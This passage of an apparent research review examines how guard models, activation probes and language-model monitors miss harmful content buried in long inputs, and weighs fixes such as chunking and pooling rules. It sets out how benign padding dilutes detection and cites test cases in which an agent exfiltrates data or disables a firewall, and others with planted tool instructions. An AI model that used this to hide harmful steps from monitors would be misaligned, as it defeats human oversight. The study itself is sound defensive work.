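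A guard's task is harder than the lookup these models performed. The lookup question names the river, while a guard has to detect anything harmful, however it is worded. The gap in score between ordinary text and the harmful passage may therefore be smaller than the gap between the random words and the river sentence.

### Guard models on passages in Wikipedia text

Chen and colleagues measured this effect on guards. They took labelled passages, both harmful and safe, from public benchmarks and padded each one with English Wikipedia text to make inputs of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. They placed the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. To keep the filler harmless, they discarded every chunk of Wikipedia that any of several guards flagged. They ran 13 open guard models on the resulting 30,400 inputs. Two of the models were run at both a strict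 and a loose setting, for a total of 15 configurations.

Mean recall on harmful passages fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768. The share of safe inputs that the guards correctly passed changed by only about one percentage point on average. The table gives recall for eight of the configurations and the share of their outputs that were not valid verdicts at the greatest length.

| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Invalid outputs at 32,768 |
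|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | 0.0% |
| NemotronGuard V2 | 64.4% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 7.5% |
| NemotronGuard V3 | 78.1% | 36.9% | 14.1% | 16.9% | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 39.7% |
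| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the lowest figures are probably due to inputs exceeding the model's context window rather than to dilution. WildGuard's base model accepts about 32,000 tokens, but 32,768 English words usually come to more than 40,000. At that length, 40% of WildGuard's outputs were not valid verdicts, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. ShieldGemma's base model accepts 8,192 tokens, and ShieldGemma classified every input as safe at lengths of 16,384 words or more.

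Inputs too long for a guard's window can't explain most of the decline, though. Mean recall had already fallen to 44% at 4,096 words, a length that fits in every guard's window.

Dilution doesn't predict every detail. NemotronGuard V2's detection rate recovered from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768. Guards also caught a passage at either end of a prompt more often than one in the middle, and the difference grew from 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. The softmax example doesn't predict this difference, because a token's position has no effect in it.

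### Repeating the harmful passage

In Chen and colleagues' control set, which repeats the harmful passage instead of adding filler, recall fell from 85% at 256 words to 68% at 32,768, a drop of 18 points. With Wikipedia filler, the same guards dropped 51 points, from 76% to 25%. These averages exclude the two loose settings, so they differ slightly from the ones above. The 18-point drop without filler could come from overflowing context windows, unfamiliar positions or other effects of length.

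The 33-point difference is only a rough measure of dilution, because repeating the passage changes more than the share of the input that is harmful. It also puts copies at the start and end, where guards detect best. Hundreds of copies of the same paragraph are also an unusual input.

General-purpose models prompted to find harmful text show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a numbered list of sentences and asked for the numbers of the hateful, offensive or toxic ones. They kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added benign ones, up to 200 sentences in all. Both recall and precision (the share of flagged sentences that are harmful) declined.

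The fall in recall is better evidence of dilution than the fall in precision, because precision drops as harmful sentences become rarer even if the checker judges each sentence the same way. For example, a checker with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a precision of 89% when 10 of 20 sentences are harmful, but 30% when 10 of 200 are. Ghorbanpour and Fraser also found that the models flagged roughly the right number of sentences but often the wrong ones. Their test included nothing like the repeated passage, so it can't separate the effect of dilution from that of the list's length.

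### From attention to verdict

Chen and colleagues then examined six of the guards internally, first measuring attention at the last token of the input, which determines a guard's verdict. With Wikipedia filler, average attention on the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, while the filler's share rose. That drop was much smaller than the 128-fold increase in length, so the guards still distinguished the passage from the filler to a considerable degree. When the harmful passage was repeated instead, attention to harmful text rose slightly.

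The gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank in all six guards. In several, it fell below zero for many harmful inputs, so the guards classified them as "safe". Repetition caused no such general shift. Across the six guards and eight lengths, attention, score gap and recall rose and fell together, even after correcting for length. The correlation was 0.65 between attention and the score gap, and 0.83 between the score gap and recall.

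These correlations don't show that lost attention causes the misses, so Chen and colleagues also tested this directly, using inputs of 8,192 words or more. When they let the guards attend only to the harmful passage, recall rose from 48% to 70%. When they let the guards attend only to the same number of filler tokens, recall fell to 24%. The gain therefore came from attending to the harmful passage, not just from shortening the input. It's odd that guards limited to filler still called about a quarter of the inputs unsafe. Either some of their correct verdicts don't depend on the passage, or masking disturbs the guards in other ways, as it did in the lookup task.

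A more targeted test changed only the attention heads that attend most to the harmful passage. In each guard, the top 5% of heads accounted for between 28% and 52% of all attention to the passage. Largely the same heads attended most to it in the base models, and fine-tuning mainly strengthened them. Multiplying their attention to the passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

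So attention at the moment of the verdict does affect detection, but much less than removing the filler, which raised detection by 22 points. Filler can also interfere with detection earlier, as each layer mixes information between tokens, and boosting attention at the last token wouldn't undo that.

### Benign text as a sign of safety

Benign text might also lower detection because it makes the input look harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied guards in systems that retrieve documents to help a chatbot answer. The study added five Wikipedia documents to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the guards' verdicts with and without them. Five guards changed their verdict on 11% of requests on average, and 72% of these changes were from right to wrong. When the guards judged chatbot responses instead, 8% of verdicts changed.

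The first document caused most of the drop in detection, and going from one to ten added little. On safe requests, the guards changed about 14% of their verdicts, but two thirds of those changes corrected an earlier false alarm. She et al. interpret the two results as a bias towards "safe" when benign text is present. They suggest that guards may associate informational prose with safe content, or may default to "safe" when an input becomes more complicated.

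Repeating the harmful passage can't show which explanation is right, because it removes the benign text as well as the dilution. Some of LongGuard's results fit a bias towards "safe" quite well. Eleven of the 15 configurations passed more of the safe inputs at 32,768 words than at 256. Recall was also 2 to 4 points higher when the filler was on a topic related to the harmful passage, perhaps because such text looks less safe. If similarity mainly made the filler compete with the passage for attention, recall should have been lower with related filler.

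But a bias triggered mostly by a single document would not explain why mean recall in LongGuard kept falling as inputs grew to 32,768 words. The amplification test also shows that attention plays some part. Bias and dilution probably both lower detection, with the bias appearing as soon as there is benign text and dilution growing with the amount. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because She and colleagues used a standard retrieval template, which may help a guard find the request among the documents.

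If benign text lowers the scores of safe inputs too, a lower threshold for long inputs could recover part of the lost recall without adding false positives. Chen and colleagues measured the score gap only on harmful inputs, so their results don't show how much this would help.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guards with three other kinds of filler. As length increased from 256 to 32,768 words, recall fell from 69% to 27% in chatbot conversations, from 84% to 49% in source code, and from 72% to 39% in Chinese Wikipedia text, so encyclopedic style alone does not explain the drop. Each figure is based on only about 50 harmful passages. Code and conversation are closer to what agents produce, but these inputs are still synthetic. The harmful passages come from safety benchmarks and are unrelated to the surrounding text, whereas a harmful step in a real transcript usually arises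 from the task.

### Chunked detection

Chen and colleagues tested two fixes that require no training. Chunked detection splits the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the guard on each, and flags the whole input if it flags any piece. Harmful text makes up a larger share of the piece that contains it than of the whole input. Attention sharpening lowers the softmax temperature in the heads that best pick out harmful passages.

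The settings for both fixes depended on input length and on whether the guard was classifying a prompt or a response. The system applied the fixes only to inputs the guard had first classified as safe, so they could add flags but not remove them. The table shows the average gain over five benchmarks, which include long attack prompts and long model responses. The scores are recall for the attacks and, for the rest, F1, which combines precision and recall.

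| Guard | Gain from chunked detection, in points | Gain from sharpening, in points |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuard V3 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| NemotronGuard V2 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Mean | +21.8 | +12.6 |

Chunking provides most of its benefit without careful tuning, since one fixed setting for all inputs gained 20.4 of the 21.8 points. YuFeng-XGuard's 22.7-point gain is less impressive than it looks because nearly 18 of those points came from an attack benchmark on which 88% of its original outputs were invalid.

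Qwen3Guard-Gen and PolyGuard gained almost nothing. Both already scored well on these benchmarks, so they had less room to improve. PolyGuard had also wrongly flagged about a third of the safe inputs at 256 words, and a guard with such a high error rate will raise more false alarms when it is run many times.

The main drawback of chunking is false positives. On the Wikipedia test, chunking raised the false positive rate from 17% to 29%, while sharpening raised it to 22%. The rate rises with the number of pieces. At 32,768 words, it was 35% with 64 pieces of 512 words and 75% with 512 pieces of 64 words. Even 35% is far above the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed.

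Ordinary text could produce even more false positives, because Chen and colleagues discarded any filler that one of their screening guards flagged. Better ways of combining segment scores may help. Zhang and Wan (2026), in *RST-Guarder*, report fewer false positives when they weight each segment's score by its role in the text.

Chunking also takes more computation than sharpening. At 32,768 words, guards using chunking processed 2.9 times as many tokens as in a single check, compared with 1.8 times for sharpening. But chunking works on any guard, while sharpening requires access to the model's internals.

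### Why sharpening recovers less

In the softmax example, halving the temperature restored nearly all the lost attention, but the effect was much smaller in real guards. At 32,768 words, halving the temperature in the best 10% of heads raised mean F1 from 40 to 56, while splitting the input into chunks of the best size raised it to 78. Cutting the temperature to a tenth in the same heads raised mean F1 only to 49.

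Sharpening attention can work very well when dilution is the only problem. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, trained a 345-million-parameter model on 8,000-token inputs. At 64,000 tokens, the model found a single planted fact in 1% of cases. They then multiplied its queries by a factor that grows with the logarithm of position, reaching only about 1.2 at that length. Without retraining, the model found the fact every time. The same change raised accuracy from 0% to just 21% on a task that requires following a chain of variable assignments.

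*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tests sharpening on the card game SET, in which a network must decide whether two cards on the table complete a valid group of three with a card in hand. Networks trained on tables of 8 cards were right 72% of the time on tables of 364. Sharpening their attention, by multiplying the scores by eight, raised this to 99.7%. The networks had already learned to rank the right pair of cards highest, and the errors came from the softmax.

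Sharpening attention makes matters worse when the wrong token scores highest, because it moves more attention to that token. Veličković and colleagues warn that this can happen in trained transformers. Hu and colleagues found a related failure in Native Sparse Attention, a design in which each token attends to a limited number of text blocks. Its attention stayed about as concentrated at 64,000 tokens as at 8,000, but the block with the planted fact ranked first in only 10% of cases, down from 29%. If a guard ranked a conspicuous but harmless passage above the harmful one, sharpening would move its attention further towards the harmless passage.

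## How activation probes combine scores over a long input

An activation probe combines its token scores with a pooling rule that takes only a line or two of code, so developers can easily change it. Attention is part of a guard model's design, so to counter dilution there, developers have to alter the model or shorten its input. The pooling rule largely determines how a probe fails on long inputs. Averaging the scores misses attacks, while taking the maximum tends to produce false alarms.

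### From token scores to one score

Kramár and colleagues built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The basic linear probe applies learned weights directly to each token's activations $x_j$, taken from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the other probes first pass $x_j$ through a small neural network, which outputs a shorter list of numbers, $y_j$. The token's score is then $s_j = v \cdot y_j$, where $v$ is a list of learned weights. Some probes also use a second list of weights, $q$, to compute $a_j = q \cdot y_j$, which determines how much the token counts. The main rules for pooling the scores of all $n$ tokens are as follows.

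| Rule | Pooled score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} s_j$ |
| Attention-weighted mean | $\dfrac{\sum_j e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$ |
| Maximum | $\max_j s_j$ |
| Maximum of rolling means | $\max_t \dfrac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{a_j} s_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} e^{a_j}}$ |

The last rule slides a window of $w$ tokens along the input, averages the scores in each window and keeps the highest average. McKenzie and colleagues introduced it in 2025 with unweighted averages. Kramár and colleagues added the attention weights and set $w$ to 10. Their probes usually have several heads, each with its own $v$ and $q$, and add up the heads' results.

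Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use a similar method in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. Their probe keeps a moving average of its scores, $m_j = \frac{1}{2}s_j + \frac{1}{2}m_{j-1}$, and uses the highest value of that average. They train the probe with an ordinary mean and switch to the moving average only when they run it.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) also uses the plain maximum. It tries to predict when an agent will leak a protected value, based on the highest token score in the agent's private reasoning before each reply.

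None of these rules becomes slower per token as the input grows. Taking a maximum requires storing only the highest score so far, and an attention-weighted mean requires two running sums, for the numerator and denominator.

### A short attack in a million tokens

Suppose an attack takes up 200 tokens that each score 4, every benign token scores −1, and the probe flags an input when its combined score is above 0. For the attention-weighted rule, suppose also that $a_j$ is 3 higher on attack tokens than on benign ones, so each attack token gets about 20 times the weight of a benign one.

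| Rule | 400-token prompt | Million-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.999 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 3.8 | −0.98 |
| Maximum | 4 | 4 |
| Maximum of rolling means | 4 | 4 |

The attack fills half of the short, 400-token prompt and 0.02% of the long one. Under the mean, the attack barely changes the long prompt's score, and the prompt would have to contain more than 200,000 harmful tokens for the probe to flag it. Softmax dilutes the attention-weighted mean in the same way as it dilutes a guard model's attention. The probe could still flag the long prompt if the gap in $a_j$ were above 7.1. But it can flag the short prompt with no gap at all, so training on short prompts does little to produce such a large one.

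The two maximum rules differ when a benign token gets a high score by accident. If one such token scores 6, the plain maximum is 6 and the probe wrongly flags the input. In a window of 10 with equal weights, nine neighbours scoring −1 each bring the average down to −0.3, so the probe does not flag the input. With a rolling mean, the probe therefore flags an input only when several suspicious tokens are close together, unless the stray token has a large attention weight.

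### Tests on prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 prompts, almost all of them short single requests. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set. They used the same set to choose the threshold, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The validation set contained no long prompts either, so they chose both the probe and its threshold using short text.

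The benign long tests were coding requests with several related GitHub repositories added to each, which brought the average length above 900,000 tokens. The long attacks were built similarly, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The table gives error rates for the main designs and two prompted monitors. Unless marked otherwise, the probes were trained without long inputs.

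| Checker | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Maximum probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Maximum probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
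| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The mean probe performed reasonably well on short attacks but was useless on long ones, much as in the worked example. The attention probe was hardly better.

In Kramár and colleagues' results on long prompts, the attention probe missed 88% of the attacks and flagged none of the benign prompts. Yet they write that attention probes suffer from "overtriggering" on long inputs, which would mean too many false alarms. The term does describe what happened when they trained a probe with attention weights and then ran it with a maximum. That probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the benign prompts.

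Kramár and colleagues selected the rolling attention probe for their further experiments. It made few errors of either kind on long prompts, so its error rates are less precise than they look. It missed 3.0% of long attacks, which would be seven misses in a test set of 231, a size consistent with the published percentages. It flagged ten of the 812 benign prompts.

The result also depends on the threshold. Kramár and colleagues repeated the analysis but weighted missed attacks one-fifth as heavily as before, which favours higher thresholds. The selected probe then missed 10.0% of long attacks and flagged 0.4% of benign long prompts. The attention probe still missed 92% of long attacks, so a modest change of threshold would not have made it effective.

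Another strong design was much more sensitive to the weighting. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model improves programs by trial and error, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at rules resembling the maximum, though they had not supplied these rules. The best design missed 4.8% of long attacks under the original weighting but 30.3% under the second. Its success on long inputs is also less surprising than the rolling probe's, because the scores that guided the search were based partly on long prompts.

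Length was no longer the selected probe's main weakness. It missed 26% of the attacks that escalated over several turns and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories. The long attacks were simpler, because each contained one complete harmful request. A ten-token window may work less well when an attacker spreads the request out. The probe might still catch such an attack, because the activations at a late token can reflect earlier text, but these tests included no long inputs with the request spread out.

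### False alarms over many looks

A maximum gives every token a chance to set off the alarm. Suppose a probe looks at a benign input $n$ times and each look has a probability $p$ of a false alarm. If the looks are independent, all of them stay quiet with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of $n$ independent looks has a false positive rate of $p$, the rate for the whole input is $1-(1-p)^n$. At $p = 5\%$, this is 40% after 10 looks and 64% after 20. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses this formula to explain why a false positive rate per look can badly misrepresent the rate per task. In practice, looks are rarely independent. Without independence, we know only that the rate for the whole input lies between $p$ and $np$, or 100% if $np$ is larger.

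The formula explains how a probe can flag almost no short prompts but most long ones. If errors on different tokens were independent, one false alarm per 1.6 million tokens would be enough to produce the 44% false-positive rate in Kramár and colleagues' test, and one per 520,000 would produce the 82% rate. A developer testing on a few thousand short prompts would probably not notice errors that rare.

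The formula, which assumes independent scores, poorly predicts how often probes flag long benign prompts. It treats a 900,000-token prompt as 90 segments of 10,000 tokens, the upper limit for a short attack in that study. The probe switched to a maximum flagged 1.9% of short benign coding prompts, so the formula predicts 82% on long ones, but the measured rate was 44%. The 20-head probe flagged 1.1% of the short prompts, which predicts 64% on long ones, and the measured rate was 82%. For the selected rolling probe, the formula predicts 47%, and the measured rate was 1.2%. Files from the same repository probably get similar scores, so 90 segments count as far fewer than 90 independent ones. The repositories may also look less like attacks than the short requests do.

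Some maximum probes also avoided the problem. One with fewer heads flagged 7.8% of benign long prompts. The selected probe flagged 1.9% when Kramár and colleagues replaced its rolling mean with a plain maximum after training. Results for the maximum designs also varied widely between random starting points, so part of the difference between 8% and 82% may be due to chance.

One reason to expect a well-trained maximum to hold up better than a mean on long inputs is that the highest benign score rises slowly with length. If benign scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 would average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million about 4.9. An attack that scores 8 standard deviations above the mean would stand out in both. Under mean pooling, the same increase in length would divide the attack's contribution by 1,000. Real scores may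 well include more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, which would make the maximum perform worse than these figures suggest.

A higher threshold on long inputs would reduce false alarms. But to keep the false-alarm rate for a whole input at 1% over 100,000 independent checks, the rate per check would have to be about one in ten million. Measuring false alarms on complete inputs of the right length is far easier than measuring a rate that low, and Gao argues for setting thresholds on whole tasks or transcripts for this reason.

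That requires enough of them. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ benign transcripts and wants to be confident that the true false positive rate is at most $\alpha$. If the rate were higher than that, all $m$ transcripts would stay below the threshold with a probability of less than $(1-\alpha)^m$. Setting this equal to the acceptable risk of error $\delta$ gives

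$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Gao calculates that limiting the false positive rate to 5% with 95% confidence requires 59 independent benign transcripts. For the 0.1% rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed on chatbot traffic, the same formula gives 2,995. Few public collections have that many long transcripts, let alone ones that are known to be benign and resemble a particular company's traffic.

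Gao also found that a probe can rank attempts well and still fail as an alarm. On AgentDojo, a test in which tool results contain planted instructions, a probe using average activations ranked attempts in which the agent obeyed the instruction above those in which it didn't 92% of the time. But with a threshold set for false alarms on 5% of tasks, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once. The probe scored ten separate attempts at each task, so the experiment bears on how to set thresholds but doesn't test long inputs.

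### Training on long inputs

A developer can also train on long inputs instead of changing the pooling rule. With this training, the attention probe's miss rate fell from 88% to 1.3%, and it flagged 1.2% of benign long prompts. The design was evidently capable of handling a million tokens, but its earlier training had not required this. In the terms of the worked example, it could learn a gap in $a_j$ large enough to outweigh the benign text.

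Training on long inputs raised the cost of training 22-fold. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of Google's accelerator chips, so Kramár and colleagues had to write software that loaded them in portions. A 22-fold increase may be acceptable for one small probe, but less so when a developer trains 100 versions of each design or has a system such as AlphaEvolve try thousands of designs.

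The rolling probe's 3.0% error rate may not be directly comparable with the 1.3% for the probe with long training. Neither of the error rates for the probe with long training fits the test-set sizes behind the other results, so Kramár and colleagues may have tested it on a different selection of prompts. Their weighted average error over all the tests was similar for the two probes, at 2.6% for the rolling probe and 2.4% for the one with long training. The pooling fix therefore seems to get most of the benefit of long training with a small part of the resources, at least when the harmful text is in one place.

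### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe can also be the first stage of a cascade, which sends difficult cases to a checker that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. The cascade accepts an input as benign if the probe's score is at most $\tau_1$, flags it if the score is at least $\tau_2$, and otherwise uses the verdict of a prompted monitor. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that begin with a probe.

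Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade that passes only some cases to Flash. The cascade had a lower weighted error than either checker alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The share of cases passed to Flash is 8% in the main results but about 3% in an appendix. The gain in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving, because the confidence intervals mostly overlap and the best setting was chosen by trying different thresholds on the test data.

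The paper does not report the cascade's errors on long inputs separately, but the pooling rule limits how well it can detect attacks in them. In the worked example, the mean score of a million-token prompt is −0.999 if it contains an attack and −1 if it does not. In practice, any range of scores wide enough to send the first prompt to the language model would also send the second. The language model would therefore have to read nearly every long prompt, or it would never receive the one containing the attack.

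False alarms are easier to correct than misses. If a maximum probe gives a benign long prompt a middling score, the language model can overrule it, and Flash by itself flagged only 0.7% of such prompts. A rule that errs towards false alarms is therefore safer for the first stage of a cascade than one that errs towards misses. But a probe that flags 82% of benign long prompts saves almost no compute. The share of prompts passed on also understates how much text the language model must process, since one prompt of 900,000 tokens is as long as 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens.

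The second checker must also work on long inputs. Flash missed 6.1% of long attacks and 8.6% of short ones. Flash-Lite missed 55% of long attacks and 11% of short ones, so replacing Flash with the cheaper model could cancel the gains from a better pooling rule.

### A recurrent probe for agent transcripts

The Gemini tests used single prompts padded with code. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) presented a probe trained on long agent transcripts. Its input is the activations of Beam, a Reflection AI model. The probe computes each token's risk score from a recurrent state of 128 numbers instead of pooling finished scores, so a score can reflect earlier messages.

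The training set contained 52,387 transcripts with a median of 18,600 tokens and a maximum of 221,000. A language model divided them into segments, each covering one request, action or explanation, and labelled over a million of these as harmful or harmless. If $s_t$ is the score at token $t$ and $y$ is the segment's label, the training loss for the segment is

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\, \ell(s_t, y), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\eta}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\eta}}$$

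where $\ell$ is the usual penalty for a wrong score and $\eta$ is a temperature. At a very high temperature all tokens count equally, as in a mean. As $\eta$ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring token counts. In a harmless segment, a low temperature thus concentrates training on the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues introduced this kind of weighting for Anthropic's probes and found it crucial to their performance.

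Alfano and colleagues compared the recurrent probe with a probe that scores each token separately, an attention probe and several prompted monitors, including the language model Kimi K3. They set each threshold to flag at most 5% of benign validation transcripts at any point, which already accounts for repeated checks within a transcript. The last column uses data from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions.

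| Checker | Harmful segments caught | Harmless segments flagged | Harmful transcripts caught | Benign coding sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 0.56% |
| Token-by-token probe | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 0.65% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 1.62% |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 0.03% |

The recurrent probe was clearly better at finding the harmful segments, but all four checkers caught similar shares of the harmful transcripts. For a developer who only wants to know whether a transcript contains harm, the recurrent state adds little at this threshold. It adds more at a stricter threshold that limits false alarms to 1% of validation transcripts, where the recurrent probe caught 80% of harmful transcripts, the token-by-token probe 76% and the attention probe 71%.

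When Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical probes with one label per transcript instead of one per segment, the probes were slightly better at recognizing harmful transcripts but much worse at locating the harm. Even with segment labels, the recurrent probe flagged 21% of the segments labelled harmless in harmful transcripts, compared with 0.8% of segments in wholly benign ones. The probe's recurrent state may keep scores high from one segment to the next. Some of these flags were probably correct, though, because a manual check found that many of the segments seemed to contain harm that the labelling model had missed.

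To examine the effect of length, Alfano and colleagues grouped segments of their synthetic transcripts by how many tokens came before them. Both the probes and the prompted monitors detected less as the preceding text grew, and the recurrent probe performed best at every length. Only 29 transcripts reached 128,000 preceding tokens, and later segments differ in content from earlier ones, so the decline may not be due to length. Harm also tends to start early in this data. Only 91 of the synthetic and purchased transcripts had their first harmful segment after the first 8,000 tokens.

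The other test measured false alarms on 3,217 benign SWE-chat sessions, the longest of which had 1.02 million tokens, almost five times the training maximum. The recurrent probe flagged 0.56% of them. Among sessions beyond 128,000 tokens, it flagged fewer than the token-by-token and attention probes did. These results from real sessions suggest that a probe can score a long session many times without raising many false alarms. However, ordinary coding sessions are easier to recognize as benign than the benign transcripts in the main test, where the probe flagged 5.4%.

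Neither test measured whether the recurrent probe still catches harm beyond 221,000 tokens. It may not, because its state starts at zero in every conversation, as in the recurrent language models that Buitrago Ruiz and Gu saw fail past their training length. The probe's 128-number state may behave differently, but finding out would require a test with harmful steps late in million-token sessions.

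### Other probe studies from late 2026

*Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, September 2026) also concerns whole agent transcripts. Its probe, TACIT, processes the transcript with a separate model, such as Qwen3-4B, so it does not need access to the agent's own activations. A classifier then uses the separate model's activations, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens, whichever does better in validation.

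On six benchmarks, the best version scored 86.2 out of 100 on a balanced form of F1, and the strongest guard model Jiao and Anderson tested, AgentDoG, scored 62.3. Much of that lead came from training on the same benchmarks. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, the two scores were 65.7 and 61.1.

They report these results by benchmark and did not vary transcript length, so the lead is little evidence about performance on long inputs. On those inputs, the mean dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, as in the Gemini tests. The last token avoids averaging, but its activations contain only what the model's attention has carried forward from earlier text, and softmax dilution can weaken that information.

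One advantage of using the last token is that its activations can reveal harm that depends on how two distant parts of a transcript fit together. In some of Jiao and Anderson's test pairs, the messages and the final action were identical, and only the description of the tool that the agent called differed. Three guard models' outputs identified the unsafe transcript no better than chance, but a direction in their last-token activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. A pooling rule can detect this sort of harm only if the model has already combined the two parts in some token's activations.

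David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to improve those activations by following the user's message with a short instruction to classify it. On 13 chat benchmarks, this helped probes with mean, attention and maximum pooling in nearly all cases, including on kinds of attack absent from training. The average gain was between 0.4 and 4.5 points, depending on the model and the pooling rule. An instruction at the end could in principle also help a model gather evidence from a long transcript, but David and Fomin tested it on chat prompts and did not vary their length.

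## Language models as monitors of long agent transcripts

A prompted monitor needs neither labelled examples nor the agent's activations, and it can compare one step of a transcript with another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked alone for very long periods. Controls that approved or blocked single actions missed sequences in which every step looked acceptable but the outcome wasn't, so OpenAI added a monitor that reads the entire transcript as it grows and can pause the session.

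A language model can monitor very long agent transcripts only if it still notices a harmful step in them. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that language models get worse as their input grows, even on tasks as simple as copying a series of repeated words. A year later, Martin and Roger used the term "context rot" for the same problem in safety monitors.

### Coding sessions of 800,000 tokens

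Martin and Roger built their long transcripts from ordinary sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For one test, they added a harmful command to one of the agent's shell commands. The added command either sent some of the user's data to an outside server or downloaded and ran a script. For the other, they took a transcript from the monitoring benchmark MonitorBench, in which the agent deliberately disables a firewall, and joined benign sessions to it. They treat the added commands as obvious and the firewall case as subtle.

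The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to review sessions after they end. The prompt lists the kinds of harm to look for, followed by the transcript and guidance on judging it. The monitor must begin its reply with "true" or "false".

On the firewall transcripts, the three models missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of benign activity than without it. These ratios depend heavily on how often each model missed the action without the benign activity. A 30-fold increase is possible only if that rate was at most 3.3%, while an increase from 40% to 80% would be only a doubling.

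Martin and Roger adjusted each model's prompt until it flagged fewer than 2% of benign transcripts, but they did not measure the false positive rate precisely. They therefore trust comparisons of one model at different lengths more than comparisons between models. Because the monitors answered only "true" or "false", it is also hard to tell whether, as transcripts grew, they lost the ability to separate harmful transcripts from benign ones or just answered "true" less readily.

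Detection also varied with position and was worst in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning caught 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also lost accuracy, but far less.

More reasoning usually raised recall elsewhere as well. But Opus 4.6 didn't use a larger reasoning budget when it had one, and GPT-5.4 didn't benefit from a larger budget when the benign text came only before the firewall transcript. Reasoning still helped somewhat more than in Bansal and colleagues' tests of small models, where writing it out hardly helped on long inputs.

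### Why detection falls inside the context window

Inputs of this length fit within all three models' context windows, so overflow doesn't explain the problem. Dilution is an obvious possible cause. By Bansal and colleagues' formula, one token among 800,000 would need an attention score 13.6 points higher than the others to get half the attention. Coding sessions are also full of shell commands that resemble the harmful one, and Liu's lookup experiments suggest that similar text draws away much more attention than unrelated text does.

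The order of the text may help distinguish a failure to recognize a harmful command from a failure to find it again later. In language models that generate text, each token can normally draw only on earlier tokens, so text after a harmful command can't change how the model processed the command. It can only make the command harder to find again when the model writes its verdict. The failures on obvious commands fit the second kind, because the monitors could identify those commands when the transcript ended right after them.

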